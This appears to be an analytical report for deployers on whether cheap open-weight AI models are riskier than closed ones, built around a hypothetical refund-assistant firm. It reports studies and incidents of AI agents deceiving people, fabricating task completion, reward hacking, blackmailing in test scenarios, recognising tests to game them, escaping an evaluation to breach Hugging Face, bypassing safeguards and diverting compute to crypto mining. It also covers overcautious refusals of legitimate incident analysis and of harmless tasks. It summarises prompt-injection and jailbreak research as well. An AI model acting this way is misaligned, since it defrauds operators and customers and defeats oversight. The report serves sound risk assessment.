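Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation made the attack easier than usual because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

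The two institutes switched off the American models' outer filters to measure the models' full ability. Their report therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop offensive work, but it doesn't show how often the public versions of the American models would have refused.

If criminals use Kimi K3 to attack company networks, a firm that runs its refund assistant on Claude is as exposed as one that runs it on Kimi. Either firm could reduce the risk by improving its network security, but not by switching models.

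### Are open weights or Chinese developers the problem?

CAISI mostly compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. If the Chinese models do worse, the reason could be their developers, open weights, age or lack of external filters. Two academic studies help separate these explanations because they also include American open-weight models.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. They ran 1,998 hijacking tasks, 1,878 tasks in which the user was the attacker, and 2,806 ordinary tasks. Each model worked inside an agent framework, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps.

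| Framework | Model | Weights | Hijacking success | Misuse success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
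| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B looks fairly resistant to hijacking overall, but this may be partly because it is less capable. It completed little more than a third of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that struggles to issue refunds will also struggle to issue fraudulent ones. In the telecom tasks, it did nearly as well as GPT-5.4 on ordinary work (65.0 percent against 71.8), but attackers hijacked it far more often (53.1 percent against 20.8). In the office workflow tasks, they hijacked it much less often than GPT-5.4 (7.2 percent against 50.8). These results don't clearly show whether open-weight models are easier to hijack.

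The framework made a large difference to hijacking rates. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut its rate by 11 percentage points. Within OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed by only 6 points, though GPT-5.5 did much better than both. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed American model, had the highest rate of all, but it ran in a different framework, which may partly explain the result.

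DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest misuse rate, slightly above GPT-5.2's in OpenAI's framework. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-source models are easier for malicious users to exploit. Their evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek, because GPT-OSS-120B, which also had trouble completing tasks, had a lower misuse rate than both closed models in the same framework.

The choice of attacks may have affected the ranking too. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had succeeded against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and used them on every model. These attacks may work better against OpenAI's models than against DeepSeek's. If so, an attacker who tailored attacks to DeepSeek V4 Pro could succeed more than 41.7 percent of the time.

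### Small and old models

The gap between open and closed models was much larger in a medical test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot, giving each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The median open-weight model violated medical ethics in 72.8 percent of its responses, compared with 23.7 percent for the median closed model.

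| Model family | Developer | Weights | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Google (US) | Closed | 28.0% |
| GPT | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Open | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Google (US) | Open | 64.4% |
| Llama | Meta (US) | Open | 80.7% |

The American Llama models did worst, and Google's open-weight Gemma models did about as badly as Qwen, so Chinese origin can't explain these results. Among open-weight models, newer and larger ones were safer. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no difference between the open-weight families after accounting for size and release date, though they compared only four families. Age mattered for closed models too. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo had a violation rate of 93.3 percent.

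The models in the study ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, so the median for open-weight models is a poor guide to a large, recent model such as GLM-5.2. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could and used one of OpenAI's models to judge the answers.

A visitor who can give orders to a hospital's robot could harm a patient, and the hospital would be responsible for that patient's care. Hospitals may also need to keep patient data on their own computers, which rules out most closed models and leaves mostly open models, which did worse in this study.

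Two inexpensive fixes did little to improve safety. Further training on medical material made only 7 of 14 models safer. For the 17 models with the highest violation rates, adding a reminder to act responsibly lowered the average rate from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. The reminder also caused one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, to refuse 96.3 percent of harmless instructions.

### Attacks written by people

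Automated tests may miss attacks that a patient human would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, at 8.5 percent.

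CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once, and that more capable models weren't always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were also likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who found a way to hijack one of the most resistant models could probably use it against many cheaper ones.

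The competition's rates are much lower than Chen and colleagues' because they include the failed attempts people made while experimenting, whereas Chen and colleagues used only attacks that had already worked on another agent. Even with a success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition, which gives developers of open-weight models a way to get outside testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. Beam is also included in a three-week contest that pays people to find hijacking attacks.

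### Filters, edited weights and new versions

In CAISI's misuse and hijacking tests, only the American models had outer filters (see the first section). The results may therefore exaggerate the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models for a firm that would use GLM-5.2 through a host with good filters or build its own filters.

CAISI's results also give only a lower bound on how easily open-weight models can be misused, because CAISI changed the prompts but not the weights. GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks well, but that offers little protection against a determined criminal with some technical skill, who could alter the weights.

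This caveat matters less for hijacking. A thief who emails the refund assistant can't edit the firm's copy of the weights, so the firm still benefits from whatever resistance the model has. But the thief can download the same model and practise on it in private. That is harder with a closed model, because its developer can see the traffic and ban the account.

Results for one version may not apply to the next. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. The model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but it could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Fangcun mainly tested how the model behaves without an attacker, the subject of the next section.

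The same version of a model can also score differently from one assessment to another. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the exploit tasks in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint report on Kimi K3, and neither document explains the difference. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

If a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, its safety score will be too favourable. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a finding by Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can recognise tests. Fangcun often saw V4.1 Flash-1017 do so too.

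### Whether CAISI's results are biased

CAISI is part of a government that promotes American AI. When CAISI published the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is also instructed to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries. Readers therefore have reason to check which models it compares and how officials present the results.

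But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. In 2025, it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also chose the ability tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick tests that favoured American models.

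The Cisco and Pennsylvania researchers, who tested an earlier model, and FAR.AI, which tested a later one, support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak. The evidence on hijacking is less consistent. In OpenClaw, Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.4 times as often as against GPT-5.5 and 1.2 times as often as against GPT-5.2. These figures come from newer models and different attacks, so they don't contradict CAISI's 12-fold gap, but they are a good reason not to assume that gap holds for current models. None of these sources reports an independent repeat of CAISI's hijacking tests on GLM-5.2.

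DeepSeek didn't immediately reply when Reuters asked about Fangcun's findings, and none of these sources includes a reply from Z.ai or Moonshot to the government tests. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a public document in which DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and has internal systems for managing risk.

Outsiders can rarely check such claims. Arab48 also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 model releases from nine large Chinese companies. The firm found results for 31 releases, and only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis stresses that the companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

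The closest thing to a Chinese reply comes from Fangcun, a testing group rather than a developer. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that its tests aimed to highlight problems common to large models, not to single out DeepSeek. The article says V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its account of a Chinese model needs the same caution as Lutnick's.

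### Measured rates for the refund assistant

The routing example in an earlier section used invented attack success rates of 2 percent for the premium model and 20 percent for the cheap one. The table replaces these with the rates Chen and colleagues measured, assuming the firm moves every task to the cheap model. The firm's $45,000 monthly saving and $9,000 loss per incident are unchanged.

| Source of the rates | Premium model | Cheap model | Planted emails a month that would cancel the saving |
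|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 20% | About 28 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tasks | 35.6% | 41.7% | About 82 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tasks | 17.7% | 41.7% | About 21 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, finance tasks | 15.5% | 54.8% | About 13 |

A firm that switches from GPT-5.2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro takes on fairly little extra risk. If the firm uses GPT-5.5 instead, far fewer attacks are enough to make the switch a bad deal, especially for work that involves money.

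The measured rates are probably higher than the firm would see from ordinary thieves. Many of the attacks hid instructions in the agent's own tools. Those attacks tended to succeed more often, and a stranger with only an email address can't carry them out. The firm's own framework could also raise or lower the rates.

The premium models also follow planted emails often enough to cause substantial losses. If 50 such emails arrived in a month and GPT-5.5 followed 17.7 percent of them, the firm would lose about $80,000 over roughly nine incidents, more than it would save by using the cheap model. At these rates, the firm needs a cap on refunds and an employee to approve large ones whichever model it chooses.

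## Are less-tested models more likely to act against their operators?

Even when no attacker is involved and an honest operator (whoever gives the model its instructions, usually the deployer) sets an ordinary task, a model can lie about the result, break a rule or do something nobody wanted. Low-cost models have behaved worse than leading closed ones in several tests of this kind, but there is no good evidence that a lack of safety testing was the cause. In July 2026, even agents from OpenAI, which publishes more about safety than most developers, broke into another company's systems.

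The refund assistant could say it had emailed a customer when the mail server was down, or issue a $300 refund when its limit was $100. It could also hide complaints about itself so that the firm wouldn't replace it. Hiding complaints would be the most alarming of these, because the assistant would have an aim of its own. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, where a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions". Lying about an email or overspending may have a simpler explanation, such as training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks. Most of the evidence on low-cost models concerns lying, rule-breaking and careless obedience.

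### Hazardous actions in SayDo

The widest gap between open-weight and closed models comes from a test with simulated robots. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven household and laboratory tasks. Each instruction was harmless in itself, but something in the scene made it dangerous to carry out. In one task, the robot had to mix a solution from two bottles that, according to the lab's records, contained bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when combined. The right response was to stop and tell someone. If a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without mentioning the hazard.

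Each task had six versions that gave the model the same information about the hazard. In the simplest, the model received a written description and recommended what an imagined robot should do. In the most realistic, it received camera images and controlled a simulated robot arm one command at a time. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model took the dangerous action. For the closed models, it shows the range across all six versions.

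| Model | Weights | In chat | Controlling the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 42% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 11–31% | 11–31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 10% or less | 10% or less |

The open-weight models' combined rate rose by 65 percentage points between chat and the simulated arm. The closed models' rate showed no measurable rise.

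A deployer that relied on the chat results could easily choose the wrong model. In chat, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about as safe as the GPT models and safer than Claude Fable 5.2, but it was far more dangerous than any of them when it controlled the robot arm. Alt suggests that developers' safety training may cover conversations much better than control of a robot, but the experiment couldn't establish the cause.

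Like a model controlling a robot arm, the refund assistant acts by issuing commands. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, one of the two largest increases came when the models first had to answer in robot commands instead of prose. Eleven tasks are too few to be confident about a single step like this. Alt also cites research by Cartagena and Teixeira in which software agents refused harmful requests in text but carried them out through their tools.

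Suppose one in every 1,000 of the refund firm's tasks, or 100 a month, has a hidden problem, such as an order that somebody has already refunded. If the SayDo rates applied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would go ahead with 80 of them and a GPT model with at most 10, while a chat test would have shown almost no difference between them. The 70 extra bad refunds would cancel the firm's $45,000 saving if each cost it more than about $640. Most refunds are smaller than that, so the switch could still save the firm money, but it might not for a company that pays out insurance claims.

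### Obedience and hostility

In SayDo, the operator had asked for the dangerous action, so the results aren't evidence that the models wanted to cause harm. In 73 percent of unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the hazard before acting, which a model that meant to do harm would have little reason to do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, reasoned that mixing the two bottles would release chlorine gas. It decided to pour anyway and mention the gas in its final report, and then told the operator that the instructions had asked for this.

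Alt's safe alternatives also suggest that the models were trying to finish the task. Ten of the tasks were repeated with a safe way to do what the operator wanted, such as putting a knife on a clear strip of worktop instead of in a child's toy box. In the two versions where models worked step by step, adding the safe option reduced unsafe actions from 40 to 25 percent.

The closed models also had weaknesses. Across the same two step-by-step versions, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the dangerous instruction immediately in only 2 of 220 episodes, but it gave in to pushback in another 54. The GPT models never gave in, but they were overcautious and left 20 and 28 percent of harmless step-by-step tasks unfinished, compared with 9 to 12 percent for the other four models. Some of those failures came from the simulator, but a deployer would count the rest as lost quality.

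SayDo is a preprint by one researcher at a robotics company, and its work has not been repeated on a physical robot. Alt says differences between individual models should be read as hypotheses.

### Lying and rule-breaking

Agents running on Chinese models have also deceived people in tests. In *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, published by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which such agents deceived, copied themselves or pushed against restrictions. Most were controlled experiments, and many were designed to provoke failures, so the count is weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

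The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* reports on one of these studies, in which agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. The agents made false claims in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88 percent with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. When they could learn from earlier rounds, deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points. That increase must come from a different measure, since adding 20 points to any of these rates would exceed 100 percent. American models in the same experiment behaved similarly.

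Another study tested 11 agents, built on Chinese and American models, with broken tools and missing files. Some made up results or files and reported the task as complete, even though they had information showing that it had failed. This kind of lie would matter most to the refund firm, because a customer who is told that a refund has gone out will stop asking for it.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule in tests by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular told the model not to output code it remembered from training, but it did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, which means getting a rewarded result by breaking the rules of the task. A deployer that checks only whether the answer is right would not notice the violation.

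The article gives no rate for these violations and doesn't compare GLM-5.3 with closed models under the same ban, so it can't show that GLM-5.3 is worse. In Gray Swan's tests, described in the first section, two closed models gamed the scoring more often than the open-weight models.

Closed models also mislead others when honesty would hinder a task. In one experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to decide which employees would do which work, and some had read private messages that weakened their own case. Claude Opus 5 misdirected the other agents in 11 of 20 cases and made false claims in 4. GPT-5.6 Sol misdirected them in 7 of 20 and made false claims in 2. Some of the false claims exaggerated how well an employee suited the work, much as open-weight models did in the main experiment. Several of the Claude agents openly refused to invent an argument.

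### Comparisons across models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) provides the best evidence that open-weight models behave worse on average. It scored 24 models on their behaviour under pressure. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open-weight models 3.41, a gap of 16 percent of the scale, and the nine lowest-scoring models were all open-weight. The study suggests that large developers probably invest more in red-teaming and in training models to behave as intended. If so, testing helps because developers act on the results.

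But OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B came seventh, ahead of several closed models, or at least most open ones. The models also differed least on corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight), where the best and worst were 0.80 points apart. The average corrigibility score was 4.24, the highest of any category. Open-weight models therefore don't seem to be far behind in the category most relevant to whether a model would openly defy its operator.

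Low-cost models can differ greatly from one another. Agarwal's audit, cited earlier to compare two set-ups of Kimi K3, also tested other models in the same blackmail scenario, 100 times each.

| Model | Harmful behaviour in the blackmail scenario | Said it was being tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 1% |
| Kimi K3, reasoning off and no filter | 22–26% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0% |
| Kimi K3, reasoning and filter on | 4% | 69% |
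| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 61% |

Kimi K3's rate was much closer to Claude's than to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Kimi K3 also did nothing harmful in two other scenarios, one about leaking information and one about murder, when it ran without a filter. A deployer could not have reliably predicted a model's rate just from knowing that it was Chinese, cheap and open-weight.

Claude's perfect score may overstate its safety. Anthropic developed the original blackmail test and has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour on it, so its models may behave better in this scenario than in unpublished ones. Its models also often recognise the test. On a version run by Neo Research, Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent for recognising the test and adjusting its answers, according to Constantin, compared with 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4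 Pro.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested explains only part of the pattern. GPT-4o's responses never described the situation as a test, yet it behaved harmfully much less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 usually recognised the blackmail test but still behaved harmfully in about a quarter of runs.

Agarwal points out that Kimi K3 had a government assessment of its hacking ability but no audit of its conduct when it was released. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues had done an independent safety evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5.

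### Incidents with heavily tested models

The July break-in is the strongest evidence that a long test record does not prove good conduct. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai had published no safety framework for that model.

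The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* mentions rogue-agent incidents at American companies but says there was no evidence that agents on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control. This does not show that Chinese models are less likely to act against their operators.

Less-tested models may simply be less able to escape. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen, though the two sets of tests weren't identical. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese cases show the same warning signs as the American ones "in less capable systems". If he is right, the next generation of low-cost models could cause more serious incidents because they are more capable, even if they are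 no more likely to act against their operators.

Incidents can also go unnoticed or unreported. The expected number of public reports is

actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose two developers' models each cause ten incidents. The first developer notices nine and discloses them all, so the public hears of nine. The second notices two and has a one-in-four chance of disclosing each, so the public may well hear of none.

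Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents in China might not be publicly reported. Incidents involving open-weight models are also harder to learn about because, as UK AISI notes, people can run copies on private systems beyond monitoring. The developer doesn't see what happens on those systems, and the company running the copy may not want to publicise an incident.

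Some Chinese developers have disclosed problems with agents that were being monitored. DeepSeek said in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to bypass safeguards, and that it had tightened access controls in response. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it.

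### Unknown risk and high risk

A model with no published conduct tests may carry a high or low risk of misbehaving, and a deployer choosing it does not know which. Suppose the refund firm thinks such a model is equally likely to have a misbehavior rate of 0.1 percent of tasks or 5 percent, which averages to 2.55 percent. On the first task, this model is as risky as a thoroughly tested one known to misbehave in 2.55 percent of tasks.

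The firm can learn much more about the untested model. If that model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks, it has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting through 100 independent trials without an incident, compared with about 90 percent if it misbehaves in 0.1 percent of tasks. After 100 clean trials, the firm can put the chance that it has the bad model at less than 1 percent, and its estimate of the average rate falls to about 0.13 percent. More trials of the second model would mostly confirm that it misbehaves in 2.55 percent of tasks.

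If the firm skips the trials, it takes on the whole 2.55 percent, and it could find out which model it has only after customers have lost money. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

The evidence so far gives deployers some reason to expect worse conduct from an unfamiliar open-weight model than from a leading closed one. But it is weak evidence about any particular model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 had very different results in the same scenario. It also doesn't separate the effect of testing from the effects of size, ability and training, so it can't show how much safer more testing would make a model.

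The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the trial as at work. In SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent when it didn't. The trial also has to use the assistant's real tools, connected to a dummy payment system. A hundred safe answers in a chat window would be weak evidence of how the assistant acts with tools, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave safe answers in 98 percent of its chat episodes.

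## Does using several models make a deployer safer if some are poorly tested?

A second, poorly tested model can make a deployer safer if it has to approve what the first one does, but it makes the deployer less safe if it can act alone. Its approval adds less protection if both models fall for the same tricks, and in published tests models often do.

A deployer that uses several models can use one to catch another's mistakes, since the two may not have the same faults. It can also keep working if a supplier has an outage or withdraws a model, as happened in June 2026 when the US government ordered the suspension of top American models overseas.

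### Hugging Face's second model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face then used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and completed the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

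The disclosure didn't name the models that refused, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It says they refused "a large part" of the work, so they presumably did some of it. This is Hugging Face's own account, but it fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. That permissiveness was useful to the investigators, though it worries government testers like CAISI.

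The Hugging Face case supports having a capable second model that will do work the first one blocks. Another closed model with similar safeguards might have blocked the same logs. Running the second model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the model had to be Chinese or cheap.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident", and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The Cloud Security Alliance, quoted by ITPro, also recommends a tested open-weight fallback. Hugging Face itself turned to GLM-5.2 before CAISI had published its hijacking results, which were relevant because an agent that reads an attacker's logs may be reading text the attacker wrote.

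A standby model would also protect the refund firm against outages. Suppose each of its two suppliers is down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 3.7 hours a month. If the outages are independent, both are down together for only about a minute a month, though a fault at a cloud company that hosts both models would stop them at once. With the invented attack success rates of 2 percent for the premium model and 20 percent for the cheap one, the average rate rises very little:

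0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 20% = 2.09%

### Three ways to combine two models

The firm could also use both models every day, with widely different results depending on how it combines them. It could split the emails evenly between them, let both read every email and allow either to issue a refund, or let both read every email and require both to approve each refund.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate if failures are independent | Rate if the cheap model fails whenever the premium one does |
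|---|---|---|
| Premium model alone | 2% | 2% |
| Even split | 11% | 11% |
| Either can issue a refund | 21.6% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 0.4% | 2% |

Splitting the emails evenly between two models gives the average of their two rates. Each email goes to only one model, so whether the models share weaknesses doesn't affect the result. Cost routing does the same with uneven shares.

If either model can issue a refund, an attack fails only when both resist it:

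1 – 0.98 × 0.80 = 21.6%

A firm could create this situation by accident, for example by giving a complaints assistant and an orders assistant access to the same mailbox and payment system. A third model with a 20 percent rate would raise the total to 37.3 percent.

If both models must approve, an attack has to fool both, which happens 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4 percent of the time when their failures are independent. But if every email that fools the premium model also fools the cheap one, the cheap model adds no protection and the rate stays at 2 percent.

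Requiring two approvals also delays honest customers. If the premium model wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid refunds and the cheap one 10 percent, and these errors are independent, 11.8 percent of valid refunds will need an employee's attention.

Majority voting can be worse than using the premium model alone. Suppose the firm adds two cheap models, each of which attacks fool 20 percent of the time, and issues a refund when any two of the three models agree. Even if the models fail independently, attacks succeed 4.6 percent of the time, mostly because the two cheap models outvote the premium one.

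### What a second approval is worth

Running the cheap model on all 100,000 tasks adds $5,000 to the firm's $50,000 monthly bill. With 50 planted emails a month, the premium model alone would allow one successful attack, which costs the firm $9,000 and its customers $36,000. Let c be the share of attacks that beat the cheap model, out of those that have already beaten the premium one. The second approval pays for itself when

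(1 – c) × $9,000 > $5,000

so c must be below about 44 percent. If the firm also counted its customers' losses, the limit would be about 89 percent.

Gray Swan's hijacking competition gives an idea of what c might be. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus.

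| Share of attacks that also beat the cheap model (c) | Attack success rate with both approvals | Firm's monthly gain | Gain for firm and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent failures) | 0.4% | $2,200 | $31,000 |
| 44% (lowest in the competition) | 0.88% | $40 | $20,200 |
| 81% (highest in the competition) | 1.62% | –$3,290 | $3,550 |
| 100% | 2% | –$5,000 | –$5,000 |

At the competition's rates, the firm would at best break even on the second approval, though it would still be worth buying if the firm counted its customers' losses. The firm could cut the cost by asking for a second approval only when the assistant is about to send money. If one task in ten involves sending money, the checks cost about $500 a month and pay for themselves unless c is above 94 percent.

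These transfer rates may be too high, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The attacks also didn't always work a second time on the model where they had first succeeded. Repeat attacks on Claude models succeeded at least half the time, so it isn't clear that a different model would have been a much better check on Opus than a second run of Opus.

Other tests have found the same one-way pattern. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks that hijacked GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for attacks that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. An attack that works on the stronger model will therefore often work on the weaker one too.

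### How alike are models' ordinary mistakes?

A second model might also catch unintentional errors, such as a refund for the wrong order. But here too, different models' errors overlap more than they would by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33 percent. On the other, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they had different developers.

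This measure starts from cases where both models are already wrong. It doesn't show how often a cheap model fails when a premium one does, which is what the refund firm needs to know. A measure called error consistency comes closer:

(observed agreement – expected agreement) / (1 – expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, the score is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap.

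In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. But this test also used multiple-choice questions, and an agent with access to a payment system may fail in other ways.

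Goel and colleagues also found that models judging other models' answers gave higher marks to those that made mistakes similar to their own. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51 percent against 41. A firm that uses one Qwen model to check another's work may get a lenient review.

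Software engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. Knight and Leveson showed experimentally that programs written by separate teams often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24 percent.

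The models' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a program must accept, so a second model may be less likely to catch rare cases. However, the stronger models in this study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, the reverse of what Kim and Goel found. Some pairs overlapped far less than others, so one pair's results are a poor guide to how well another pair would work together.

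Even when one model in a group gives the right answer, the deployer has to identify which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 34.2 percent right. When it was paired with MiniMax M2.7, a cheap open-weight model, at least one of the two was right on 45.3 percent, more than with any other second model. At least one of the nine was right on 57.9 percent. For some of the remaining 42.1 percent, the answer counted as correct was only what one patient's doctor had done, so some of the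 models' answers may have been medically reasonable.

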